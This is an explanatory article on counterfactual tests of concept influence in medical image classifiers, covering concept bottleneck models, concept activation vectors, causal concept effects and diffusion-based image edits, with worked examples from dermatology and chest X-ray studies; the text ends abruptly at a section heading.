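# Counterfactual tests of concept influence in medical image classifiers: finding shortcuts and mislabelled concepts

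## What are concepts, shortcuts and concept labels in medical image classifiers?

In a counterfactual test of concept influence, the tester changes one named visual feature of a medical image, such as a bluish-white film over a mole or a ruler beside it, tries to keep the rest of the image the same, and measures how much a diagnostic program's output changes. Several research groups have built such tests, under different names and with no shared protocol. Most of the work concerns photographs of skin lesions, with a smaller amount on chest X-rays and ultrasound. Researchers use the tests to find programs that base diagnoses on the wrong evidence, and the tests may also help find errors in the records that describe the images.

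### What a classifier puts out

A medical image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and outputs a number for each possible diagnosis. Developers train it on thousands of images with known diagnoses, adjusting its weights until the numbers fit those diagnoses. Nobody specifies which features it should use, so any pattern that correlates with the diagnosis in the training images can drive the output, whether or not a doctor would accept it as evidence.

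The raw output is the logit, z, which can be any positive or negative number. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 means 50%. The choice of scale matters when measuring how far an output moved. A rise of 3 in the logit always multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 20, but it can raise the probability from 2% to 29% for one lesion and from 50% to 95% for another.

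The user sets a threshold to turn the score into a decision. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that score below it. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but also causes more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, a disturbance that raises every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged but can sharply reduce specificity at a fixed threshold.

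None of these figures shows which image features produced the output. Two classifiers with the same AUC may depend on quite different features.

### Concepts and the seven-point checklist

In this field, a concept is a visual property with a human name. According to *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), dermatologists learn a standard vocabulary of shapes, textures and colours so that a colleague can picture a lesion from its description. A "plaque", for instance, is a raised area more than 1 cm across and less than 1 cm high. Concepts can also be non-medical, such as a ruler, a hair or an ink mark in the picture.

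The most common concepts in melanoma research come from the seven-point checklist, a scoring rule for dermoscopy (examining skin through an illuminated magnifier). The checklist appeared in 1998, according to *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (Steppan and Hanke, 2021). Its developers chose the seven criteria because they often accompany melanoma, and tried the checklist on 342 growths of pigment cells: 117 melanomas and 225 atypical naevi (unusual-looking moles).

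Three of the criteria are major:

- an atypical pigment network, a brown mesh whose lines vary in width and spacing;
- a blue-whitish veil, a hazy film over part of the lesion;
- atypical vascular structures, meaning visible blood vessels of irregular form.

The other four are minor:

- irregular streaks, dark lines that run outwards at the edge;
- irregular dots and globules, small round specks of pigment;
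- irregular pigmentation, dark blotches without internal structure;
- regression structures, pale or grey-blue areas where part of the lesion has faded.

On the checklist, a doctor adds up points for the structures that look suspicious and compares the sum with a threshold. *Diagnosing Skin Lesions from Images with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kawahara, 2019) uses two common thresholds, 1 and 3. At a threshold of 1, a single suspicious structure is enough to flag the lesion. *Interpreting Mechanisms of Prediction for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Coppola, 2020) describes the checklist as more sensitive and less specific than the ABCD rule, another scoring rule for the same purpose. Even the textbook signs are only statistical evidence, because harmless moles can show them. A classifier that responds to one of these signs will therefore sometimes be wrong even though the sign is medically valid.

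### Which datasets record concepts

A concept label records whether an image shows a given concept. Such labels are scarce because someone with training has to check every image for every concept. Studies in this area repeatedly use five public datasets, and the two largest contain no concept labels.

| Dataset | Images | Concept labels | Diagnosis labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 1,011 cases, each with a dermoscopic and an ordinary clinical photograph | All seven checklist structures, by experts | Melanoma and other skin lesions |
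| PH2 | 200 dermoscopic images from one Portuguese hospital | Five of the seven structures, plus colours, by dermatologists | 80 common naevi, 80 atypical naevi, 40 melanomas |
| SkinCon | 3,886 clinical photographs from two older collections | 48 general skin concepts, by one dermatologist | Taken over from the older collections |
| ISIC 2020 | 33,126 dermoscopic images of 2,056 patients | None | Melanoma (584 images) or benign |
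| HAM10000 | 10,015 dermoscopic images from two sites | None | Seven diagnostic classes |

*7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets* (Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2018) introduced Derm7pt. Its images come from the *Atlas of Dermoscopy*, a published teaching collection, and cases selected for an atlas may be clearer than those seen in a clinic. PH2 has no annotations for vascular structures or pigmentation, so researchers cannot use it to check labels for either.

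SkinCon covers skin disease in general. Daneshjou and her colleagues took 3,230 of its photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection drawn from two online atlases, and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images, where a biopsy confirmed every diagnosis. A dermatologist with six years' experience labelled the photographs for 48 concepts, and other dermatologists checked a portion of the labels. Only 22 of the 48 concepts appear in at least 50 of the Fitzpatrick 17k images.

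In the two large dermoscopic collections, "label" means diagnosis, and the diagnoses rest on different kinds of evidence. *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2020) describes ISIC 2020, in which pathology reports confirmed all 584 melanomas. Another 31,118 images show lesions that no one biopsied. These count as benign because they stayed unchanged for at least six months or because experts agreed that they looked benign. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) reports pathology for 53.3% of its images. The other diagnoses rest on follow-up, the agreement of two experts, or confocal microscopy, which images living skin at close to single-cell resolution.

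The way a dataset is collected can link the diagnosis to features unrelated to the disease. In HAM10000, 3,954 images came from one Viennese camera system used to monitor patients with many moles, and only 24 of them (0.6%) are melanomas. Of the 2,259 images from a skin cancer practice in Queensland, 342 (15%) are melanomas. A classifier could therefore use the look of the Viennese camera's images as evidence against melanoma, though these counts do not show that any classifier does. Rotemberg and colleagues tried to reduce such links in ISIC 2020 by choosing images from similar dates for patients with and without a melanoma, so that lighting and camera type would differ less between the groups.

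### Concept bottleneck models and predicted labels

Some classifiers contain the concepts by design. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts a score for each named concept and then computes the diagnosis from those scores. In *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wang, Hou and Chen (2024) write that these models are attractive because a doctor can read the concept scores, adjust one, and see the diagnosis change. The drawback, they add, is that the training images need detailed concept annotation.

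When the second step is linear, the arithmetic is simple. The logit equals a constant plus each concept score times its weight:

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Raising one concept score by one unit, with the others fixed, changes the logit by that concept's weight. Daneshjou and her colleagues built a model of this type on top of an existing skin classifier, using the 22 better-represented SkinCon concepts. Ulcers had a weight of +1.19 towards malignancy, telangiectasia (small widened blood vessels) had +1.02, and pustules had −0.84. These weights make clinical sense, since cancerous skin tends to ulcerate and several skin cancers show widened vessels. But the model still classified the biopsy-confirmed images poorly, with an AUC of only 0.639.

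Most classifiers have no such layer of concepts, so testers have to supply concept labels from outside. If the images have none, testers often use a model to predict them. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this for ISIC 2020 in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, using a concept bottleneck model's predictions as labels for all seven checklist structures. Such predictions, called pseudo-labels, turn roughly a thousand expert-labelled cases into labels for tens of thousands of images, but they include the model's mistakes.

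The size of those mistakes depends on the concept. Rahman and colleagues trained a second bottleneck model on the expert labels of Derm7pt and compared its predictions with the expert judgements in PH2, which came from another centre. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.92 for streaks, regression structures and the blue-whitish veil, 0.70 for atypical dots and globules, and 0.58, not much better than guessing, for telling an atypical pigment network from a typical one. Experts can mislabel images too, but their errors on separate images may partly cancel out, whereas a model that has mistaken one visual pattern for another is likely to repeat the mistake wherever the pattern occurs.

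### Three explanations for the same movement

If a tester changes a concept in an image while trying to keep the rest of the image fixed, the size of the resulting change in the melanoma score is the concept influence score. If the melanoma score goes up, there are at least three possible explanations.

One is that the classifier uses a real sign of disease, and uses it properly. Rahman and colleagues cite an audit of five dermatology classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues, who combined computer-generated counterfactual images with the judgement of dermatologists. The classifiers responded to patterns of pigmentation within the lesion, as dermatologists do. A large influence score for such a concept is good news. (The same classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and to the colour balance of the photograph, which is less good.)

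A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the dataset without being evidence of the disease. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case in dermatology. In 2018, the team tested a neural network that had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and was already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 benign naevi and 23 melanomas, first unmarked and then marked with gentian violet, the purple ink that surgeons use on skin.

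Without ink, the network had a specificity of 84.1%, with 17 false alarms among the 107 naevi (harmless moles). With ink, specificity fell to 45.8%, with 58 false alarms. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100% because the network detected one more melanoma. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most naevi. The ink raised the scores of naevi over the threshold.

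This was in effect a counterfactual test. Its strength is that the ink was real and the lesion under it did not change. When Winkler and colleagues cropped the images to remove the ink, specificity rose to 97.2%. That is higher than for the unmarked photographs, so cropping must have done more than undo the marking. For example, it also removed surrounding skin. They suggest that the network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training. This is plausible because doctors mark lesions they plan to remove, but the experiment measured only the network's response to ink, not how often ink appeared in its training data.

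The remaining explanation is a mislabelled concept, one whose labels are wrong for some images, either at random or systematically. The pigment network in the comparison with PH2 is a likely example. If a tester used that model's predictions as labels for "atypical network" in images like those of PH2, many of the labels would disagree with the local experts. Part of the disagreement might come from the experts, because two centres can draw the line between typical and atypical in different places. Either way, the concept's name may not describe what the images show. If the images labelled "atypical network" mostly share a dark colour, a test built from those labels will change darkness, and the tester will attribute the resulting change in output to the pigment network. Random errors are more likely to blur the concept and weaken the score, which can hide the influence of a sign the classifier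 does use.

The influence score is a single positive or negative number, and it can be the same whether a concept is a real sign of disease, a shortcut or mislabelled. A real sign needs no correction. A shortcut calls for different training data or a different way of taking pictures, and a mislabelled concept calls for a dermatologist to look at the images again. More than one explanation can apply, since a classifier may use a real sign whose labels are also faulty.

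The SkinCon model also gave scars a weight of −0.71, towards a benign diagnosis. Daneshjou and her colleagues note that scarring often accompanies harmless conditions, but also that recurrent skin cancers grow near the scars of earlier operations. The weight could reflect sound medicine, an accident of which photographs ended up in the atlases, or loose use of the label "scar", and its value doesn't show which. Every test of this kind has the same limitation. If changing a concept changes the output, the classifier may be using a real sign or a shortcut, or the concept may be mislabelled.

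## How is a concept's influence scored inside the model?

A neural network turns pixels into a diagnosis through layers of intermediate numbers. To test a concept, a tester can change some of those numbers and recompute only what comes after them. This is quick and needs no image editing, but it is hard to know which numbers represent the concept.

### Overwriting a value in a concept bottleneck

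In a concept bottleneck model each named concept has its own number. The tester overwrites that number, leaves the other concepts as the model predicted them, and recomputes the logit:

influence of a concept = logit(concept = 1) − logit(concept = 0)

Take an invented melanoma model with three concepts:

logit = −2 + 1.5 · veil + 0.8 · network + 1.2 · ruler

For one photograph, the model predicts 0.9 for a blue-whitish veil, 0.2 for an atypical network and 1 for a ruler. The logit is −2 + 1.35 + 0.16 + 1.2 = 0.71, which gives a melanoma probability of 0.67. Setting the ruler to 0 lowers the logit to −0.49 and the probability to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, this changes the diagnosis from melanoma to benign.

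The ruler's influence is simply its weight, 1.2, and because the model is linear it is the same for every photograph.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older design with modern networks. One of their models graded knee osteoarthritis from X-rays by first predicting ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Its last step was a small non-linear network, so the influence of a bone spur could depend on the other nine findings. A tester therefore has to compute the influence for each image and then average the results.

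Their second task, identifying birds, raised two practical problems. First, some of the models passed concept logits to the last step instead of probabilities, and a logit has no natural values for "absent" and "present". The team used the 5th and 95th percentiles of each logit in the training data for these, a choice they call ad hoc. Second, some concepts exclude each other. A wing recorded as red is usually not also black, so the team changed all the wing colours together. The melanoma checklist has the same problem, because setting "atypical network" to 1 while leaving "typical network" at 1 describes a lesion that cannot exist.

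Koh and colleagues stress that they change the model's predicted value for a concept, not the concept in reality. Swelling might predict arthritis well without causing it, and a model could then give swelling a large weight. The influence score would correctly measure how much the model relies on swelling, but it wouldn't show whether swelling causes arthritis.

### Correcting a mistake with concept directions

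Most classifiers have no bottleneck. A late layer holds an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image, and usually no single number stands for a concept such as a veil. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed representing a concept as a direction in the network's activations instead. The tester collects images with and without the concept, records the activations for each, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them. Moving an image's activations along the CAV should add the concept, and moving them the opposite way should remove it.

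Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, use CAVs to explain individual errors. Their method, CCE for short, starts from a misclassified image whose correct class is known. It then searches for a small mix of concept changes that would correct the mistake:

minimise L(y, t(e + w₁m₁v₁ + … + wₙmₙvₙ)) + α(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) + β‖w‖

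Here e is the image's embedding, t the layers that follow it, y the correct class and vᵢ the CAV of concept i. The loss L is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The factor mᵢ is the largest amount of the concept in the images used to learn it, so a weight wᵢ of 1 adds that amount. The two penalty terms keep the weights small, and the α term pushes many of them to zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts.

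Each concept's score is its weight. A large positive weight means that adding the concept would help correct the mistake, and a large negative weight means that removing it would help.

Left alone, the search could "correct" a picture by adding a ruler to one that already has a ruler. Abid and colleagues rule this out with validity constraints. Let sᵢ be the image's position relative to the concept's boundary, positive when the concept is present:

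- if sᵢ > 0, then wᵢ cannot be positive, because the concept is already there;
- otherwise, wᵢ can be at most (mᵢ − sᵢ) / mᵢ, so the edited embedding never holds more of the concept than the largest amount observed.

Similar limits apply to removal. After every step of the search, the program moves any weight outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit. The limits keep each concept realistic on its own, but they don't guarantee that the combined embedding matches a possible photograph.

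Abid and colleagues tried the method on a classifier of 114 skin conditions that was trained on Fitzpatrick 17k and was right only 20% of the time. They learned eight extra concepts, among them dark skin, hair, blur and zoom, most from 25 pairs of images. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data included 259 images of the lightest skin tones and 24 of dark skin. The classifier misclassified 24 test images that showed this condition on dark skin. In 23 of them, dark skin was among the three concepts with the most negative scores.

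That fits the imbalance in the training data, but all 24 images showed dark skin, so the constraints let the search remove that concept but not add it. Only concepts that the method judged present could rank among the top three negative concepts, so reaching the top three was easier than the full list of 176 concepts suggests. Running the same test on a condition with balanced training images would show how much of the result comes from the imbalance.

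The chest X-ray test used a classifier for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) trained on frontal images from one American centre. The team tested it on images from Stanford, which included side views. They randomly selected 150 misclassified side views, and "lateral view" had the most negative score in every one. In both tests, the method identified a kind of image that was rare or missing in training, which is a different fault from a shortcut.

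Daneshjou and colleagues applied CCE to DeepDerm, an existing network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. They learned CAVs for 22 SkinCon concepts from 50 pairs of images each, and ran the test on Diverse Dermatology Images because DeepDerm's training data overlapped with Fitzpatrick 17k. In one example, the network had misclassified a malignant lesion as benign. According to the scores, the presence of telangiectasia, ulceration or friability (tissue that looks ready to bleed), all of which occur in skin cancer, would have moved the prediction towards malignant. Such examples illustrate the method but don't show how often its explanations made sense.

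### Taking the concepts from text

Learning a CAV takes labelled images, which are scarce in medicine. In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts*, Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler (2024) replace the images with phrases. Their method, CoCoX, has the same name as a different method from an unrelated group in 2020.

The scoring relies on a vision-language model, which places chest X-rays and text in a shared space. For each concept, the program encodes two sentences, one describing an X-ray with that finding and one describing an X-ray with no finding. The difference between the two encodings, scaled to length 1, is the concept's direction. The team built 192 directions, 174 from radiologists' terms and the rest from ChatGPT's answers about what each disease looks like.

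These directions lie in the vision-language model's space, but the classifier has its own, so two small networks translate between the two spaces. The team trained them so that an embedding mapped to the other space and back ended up close to where it started. The search then runs much as in CCE. It penalizes large weights but drops CCE's range limits for each concept, and it stops when the prediction changes.

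As a sanity check, the team added each disease's name to the list of concepts and used the program to turn 100 normal images into examples of that disease. The name ranked first in 99% of cases for an enlarged heart, 100% for fluid around the lung and 98% for collapsed lung tissue. However, they ran this check on a classifier built directly on the vision-language model. That classifier needs no translation, so the check didn't test the translating networks that an ordinary classifier would depend on.

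They also compared the top concepts with lists of features that radiologists had named for each disease. For a standard network called DenseNet121, the top five concepts recovered 97% of the main features for an enlarged heart, 46% for fluid and 55% for collapsed tissue. The top ten recovered 100%, 78% and 69%.

High agreement is stronger evidence that the concepts are sound than that the classifier is. The shared space links an enlarged heart with phrases such as "increased cardiac diameter" because radiologists write about the two together, so a classifier that relied on a shortcut might produce much the same list. To check whether the list would differ, a tester would need a classifier with a known shortcut and a phrase for that shortcut among the concepts.

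### Measuring the slope instead

Kim and colleagues had proposed a simpler use of the CAV, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). For each image of a class, the program computes how steeply the class logit h rises at the image's present position when the activations move along the CAV:

S(x) = ∇h(e) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 for "veil" and melanoma means that in 90% of the melanoma images, a tiny step towards "veil" would raise the melanoma logit.

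Any two groups of images produce a CAV, even groups chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with new random comparison images each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ from 0.5. In an early medical use on a model that grades diabetic eye disease, a sign of level 2 disease scored high for level 1. The model often graded level 1 patients as level 2, so the score suggested a plausible cause of a known error.

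In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) applied TCAV to a dermoscopy network that another group had trained to separate naevi, melanomas and seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless warty growths). They learned concepts from the Derm7pt and PH2 datasets, trained 20 CAVs per concept, and compared their scores with those of 50 CAVs learned from randomly assigned labels.

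With the Derm7pt concepts, the results matched the textbook criteria. Typical networks, regular streaks and regular dots and globules counted towards a naevus, while atypical networks, irregular streaks, regression structures and the blue-whitish veil counted towards melanoma. With PH2, several concept classifiers did little better than the random ones, and the team left out any with an accuracy below 55%.

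Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses the concepts much as dermatologists do, but their CAVs may partly represent the diagnosis itself. If most images with irregular structures in a teaching collection are melanomas, a CAV for "irregular streaks" is partly a CAV for "melanoma", and any competent melanoma classifier would respond to it. Nearly all the concepts that counted towards melanoma also counted towards keratosis, which gives some reason to suspect this problem. The team point out that keratoses can show dots, blue-grey areas and network-like structures, but a CAV that simply pointed away from naevi would produce the same pattern.

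In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the exercise on 48 skin-lesion models trained on three datasets. They found that 78.1% of the TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5, and that scores changed little when they tested a model on images from another source. This stability is useful, but a CAV that mostly tracks the diagnosis could also be stable.

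A small step along a CAV can also affect the logit differently from adding or removing the concept. Suppose a veil with signal s in the network adds 3 · max(0, s − 2) to the logit, so it has no effect until s exceeds 2. For an image with s = 1, the slope is zero, so TCAV does not count the image as positive. Yet adding a clearly visible veil, with s = 4, would raise the logit by 6. The TCAV score also does not reflect the size of the slope. A concept that raises every logit by a trivial amount scores 1, while one that raises the logit by a large amount in half the images and has no effect in the rest scores 0.5.

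Abid and colleagues compared the two kinds of step on animal classifiers they had trained to rely on a planted feature, such as snow in every picture of a dog. Ranking concepts by the effect of one full-sized step put the planted feature in the top three for 91% of the misclassified images, compared with 0.3% when ranking by slope. The gap is very large, although the comparison is a little unfair because the slope was meant for whole classes, not single images.

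Both kinds of step assume that moving along the CAV changes only one concept. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. If the CAVs for "veil" and "regression" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving one unit towards "veil" also moves the image 0.6 units towards "regression". Because of this cross-talk, part of the veil's score may be due to regression. Koh and colleagues similarly object that a direction found after training, even one that predicts a concept well, does not show how to change that concept alone.

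### Searching for the smallest change that flips a diagnosis

Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, combine a concept bottleneck with a search. They add a concept layer to an already-trained image model. A linear mapping converts the model's features into the space of BioMedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on about 15 million medical images with text. They predict named concepts from the mapped features, and a linear layer predicts the diagnosis from those concepts.

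The main test used ovarian ultrasound, with 361 samples for training, 164 for testing and 644 from a different distribution. The 34 concepts came from clinical records and included ascites (fluid in the abdomen), locules (separate chambers in a cyst) and papillary projections (small growths on a cyst's inner wall).

For a wrong prediction, the program looks for a small set of concept changes that produces the right one:

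1. It computes how steeply the correct diagnosis's logit changes with each concept value, and ranks the concepts by the size of that slope, ignoring its sign.
2. It sets the top concept to 0 and then to 1, and checks whether either value flips the prediction.
3. If not, it tries all four combinations for the top two concepts, all eight for the top three, and so on up to a fixed limit.

The procedure doesn't guarantee a minimal result, although the study calls it minimal. In a linear layer, a concept's slope is its weight, so the ranking is the same for every image with the same target diagnosis. A concept with a large weight ranks near the top even if its value is already 0 and lowering it can have no effect.

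In the invented melanoma model, this can cause an audit to miss a shortcut. Suppose the lesion is benign, so the program has to bring the logit of 0.71 below zero. The veil has the largest weight, and setting it to 0 lowers the logit to −0.64. The search stops there and reports only the veil. Setting the ruler, which is the shortcut, to 0 would also have flipped the diagnosis, but the program never tries it.

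The team also used the successful changes to train the last layer, keeping everything before it fixed. Each corrected set of concept values, paired with the right diagnosis, became an extra training example.

| Model | Accuracy, easier test set | AUC, easier test set | Accuracy, harder test set | AUC, harder test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image models | 0.890 | 0.920 | 0.730 | 0.840 |
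| Bottleneck before fine-tuning | 0.850 | 0.916 | 0.740 | 0.839 |
| Bottleneck after fine-tuning | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.753 | 0.839 |

On the harder set, accuracy rose from 0.740 to 0.753, which is about eight more correct answers if that set is the one with 644 samples. The AUC did not change, so the retrained layer ranked the cases no better overall. On the easier set, adding the bottleneck lowered accuracy by four points, and fine-tuning recovered none of them. On 1,000 chest X-rays with ten concepts, accuracy rose from 57% to 59%. The AUC improved for three of the five findings, stayed the same for one and fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for oedema (fluid in the lungs). One reason for the small gains may be that the search chose only extra examples that the last layer already classified correctly.

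The search used by Thapa and colleagues finds concept changes that flip the prediction, but it has no step that separates causal concepts from spurious ones. A flip looks the same whether the concept is a real sign, a shortcut or mislabelled. The team say their method does make this distinction, and they support their "spurious" verdicts with case studies, in which changing such concepts corrected false predictions, and with the judgement of clinical experts. Individual cases can be convincing, but they don't show how often the verdict would be right.

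It is also uncertain how well the concept values match their names. When the team used the mapped features to recognise the five chest findings from text alone, accuracy was 33.3%, compared with about 20% for guessing among five balanced classes. BioMedCLIP's own features reached only 33.9%, so the mapping lost little accuracy, but the original features were already weak at this task.

### When the number does not measure the named concept

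Overwriting a concept value tests how the last layer uses that number, but not whether the number measures the concept. The value for "veil" may also carry information about something else, a fault known as concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example from a model that predicts whether a person is male. The model's value for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the prediction.

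Leakage is possible because a concept label is yes or no, while the predicted value is usually a fraction. Values of 0.61 and 0.68 both mean "probably a veil", but the difference can depend on the camera or the ruler, and the last layer can learn to use it. Training the concepts and the diagnosis together encourages this, since any value that improves the diagnosis lowers the training loss. Yet *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports leakage even when developers train the concept predictors before considering any diagnosis. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes one such experiment, in which a model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits with only two concepts active. The concepts were nearly uninformative, but their fractional values still allowed high accuracy.

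*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates two forms. In task leakage, the predicted value carries more information about the diagnosis than the true concept does:

I(predicted concept; diagnosis) > I(true concept; diagnosis)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the value for one concept carries extra information about another. For example, a "veil" value might partly reflect the pigment network.

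One way to detect leakage is to look for accuracy that the concepts cannot explain. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) subtracts the best accuracy achievable from the true concept labels from the model's accuracy. If the true labels allowed 80% and the model reached 86%, the other six points would have to come from somewhere else. A score below 80% would not rule out leakage, because a model that predicts concepts poorly could leak a good deal and still score that low.

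High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either. Koh and colleagues warn that a model can score well on concepts by learning spurious correlations if the validation images contain the same ones. They also trained a knee model with very little weight on concept accuracy, which left its bottleneck misaligned with the concepts. Intervening on this model by replacing its predicted findings with the true ones, as a radiologist correcting it would, slightly increased its error.

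Developers can round each value to 0 or 1 before the last layer uses it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to restrict the information that passes through. Rounding doesn't correct a detector that has learned the wrong pattern. If the "atypical network" detector outputs 1 for every dark lesion, the concept is still mislabelled after rounding.

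Leakage can also make a concept's score wrong even when the concept's value is accurate. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) lists two ways to intervene on a bottleneck model, either correcting the predicted concept or editing the raw input so that the concept appears or disappears. Suppose that in the invented melanoma model, the presence of a ruler also raises the veil value by 0.3. Overwriting the ruler value lowers the logit by 1.2, as before. Removing the ruler from the photograph would also lower the veil value from 0.9 to 0.6, so the logit would fall by 1.65, giving a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.38. If the developers had not included a ruler concept, the bottleneck could not score rulers, and the tester would attribute the ruler's effect to the veil, a genuine sign of melanoma.

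## How is a concept's influence scored by editing the image?

Removing the ruler from the photograph and running the whole classifier again detects effects that overwriting one internal value would miss. It also needs no access to the network's internals, so a tester can apply it to a commercial product that returns only a score. The hard part is making the new photograph. Winkler and colleagues could draw ink on real skin, but nobody can add a blue-whitish veil to a real lesion, so for most concepts a second program has to produce the edited image.

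### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the score a formal definition. For a classifier f and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

E stands for the average over images. The do(…) notation, which comes from causal inference, means that the tester sets the concept and leaves everything else alone, instead of selecting images that already show it. The tester makes one version of each image with the concept and one without, averages the classifier's outputs for each set, and subtracts. In a drug trial, this difference is called the average treatment effect.

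Dropping the do(…) gives a different quantity, the difference between existing images with and without the concept. An invented case shows how far apart the two can be. Take 100 melanomas, 80 of which have a ruler in the picture, and 100 naevi, 20 of which have one. The classifier ignores rulers and gives every melanoma 0.9 and every naevus 0.1. Its average outputs are:

- for images with a ruler, (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.74;
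- for images without a ruler, (20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.26.

Adding or removing a ruler changes none of the outputs, so the causal concept effect is 0. The observed difference is 0.48, which looks like a strong influence, but all of it arises because most of the pictures with rulers show melanomas.

Suppose a second classifier uses only the ruler, and gives 0.74 to every image that has one and 0.26 to every image that doesn't. Its observed difference is also 0.48, but this time the causal effect is 0.48 as well.

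Comparing images within each diagnosis would show that rulers don't affect the first classifier, because its melanomas score 0.9 with or without one. But this comparison only works if rulers aren't correlated with anything else that affects the output. If doctors also tend to use a ruler when a lesion is large, the comparison can't separate the effect of the ruler from the effect of size. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all such factors for real photographs, so they change the image instead.

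They showed the problem with pictures of a single red or green bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. The network ignored colour, and recolouring the bars confirmed a causal effect of 0.00. Yet the observed difference was 0.21, and colour's TCAV score was 0.76. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the network did use colour. The causal effect was then 0.58, which the observed difference of 1.00 overstated.

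The effect is an average, so a concept scores 0 if it raises the output by 0.3 in half the images and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest. The definition assumes that one concept can change alone, but Goyal and colleagues note that this may not be possible when concepts exclude each other.

### When a generator has to make the second image

For images they could not alter exactly, Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Their version also takes the concept's value as an input, so changing that value should change the concept in the rebuilt image. In one method, they generated a pair of images from the same random code, with the concept switched on in one and off in the other. In the second, they encoded a real image, rebuilt it with the concept flipped, and compared the result with the original.

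The second approach, editing real images, sometimes missed much of the effect. In one test, the team pasted an object into 99% of bathroom photographs and 1% of shower photographs. The true effect on the classifier was 0.694, which pairs generated from scratch estimated at 0.651 and edits of real images at only 0.345. In one of the bar datasets, the true effect was 0.39 but edits of real images gave 0.04, so a tester relying on them would have concluded that colour hardly mattered. On datasets of coloured digits and celebrity faces, both approaches came close to the reference values.

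This is a concern for medicine, where testers usually want to edit real patients' images. One possible cause is that the code for a real image still contains traces of the original concept, which the decoder then puts back. Another is that the test compares a rebuilt image with an untouched one, so any blur from rebuilding also affects the score. Comparing the edited image with a rebuilt but unedited one would remove this second problem.

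Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on a generator. The first treats the class label as the concept, which should produce a large effect. On the coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The second uses a meaningless concept assigned to images at random, which should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but passing both doesn't prove them right, because a generator could draw digits well and still change two related concepts together.

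### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

Most recent work uses diffusion models or closely related models. To train one, developers add random noise to images, from a faint grain to pure static, and the network learns to estimate the noise. It can then produce an image by starting from static and removing a little noise at a time. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns back into pixels.

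To edit a photograph, the program adds only part of the noise:

noisy version = √a · compressed photograph + √(1 − a) · random noise

Most of the photograph remains when a is close to 1, and almost none remains when a is close to 0. The network then removes the noise while an extra signal pushes the result towards the desired change. More noise allows a bigger change but preserves less of the patient's lesion. The network fills in the lost detail from patterns in its training images, so an edit can contain features that came from neither the photograph nor the classifier.

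The designs differ mainly in whether the extra signal comes from the classifier under test or from a named concept. If it comes from the classifier, someone has to work out afterwards what changed, while with a named concept the tester has to check that the concept is what changed.

### Edits steered by the classifier

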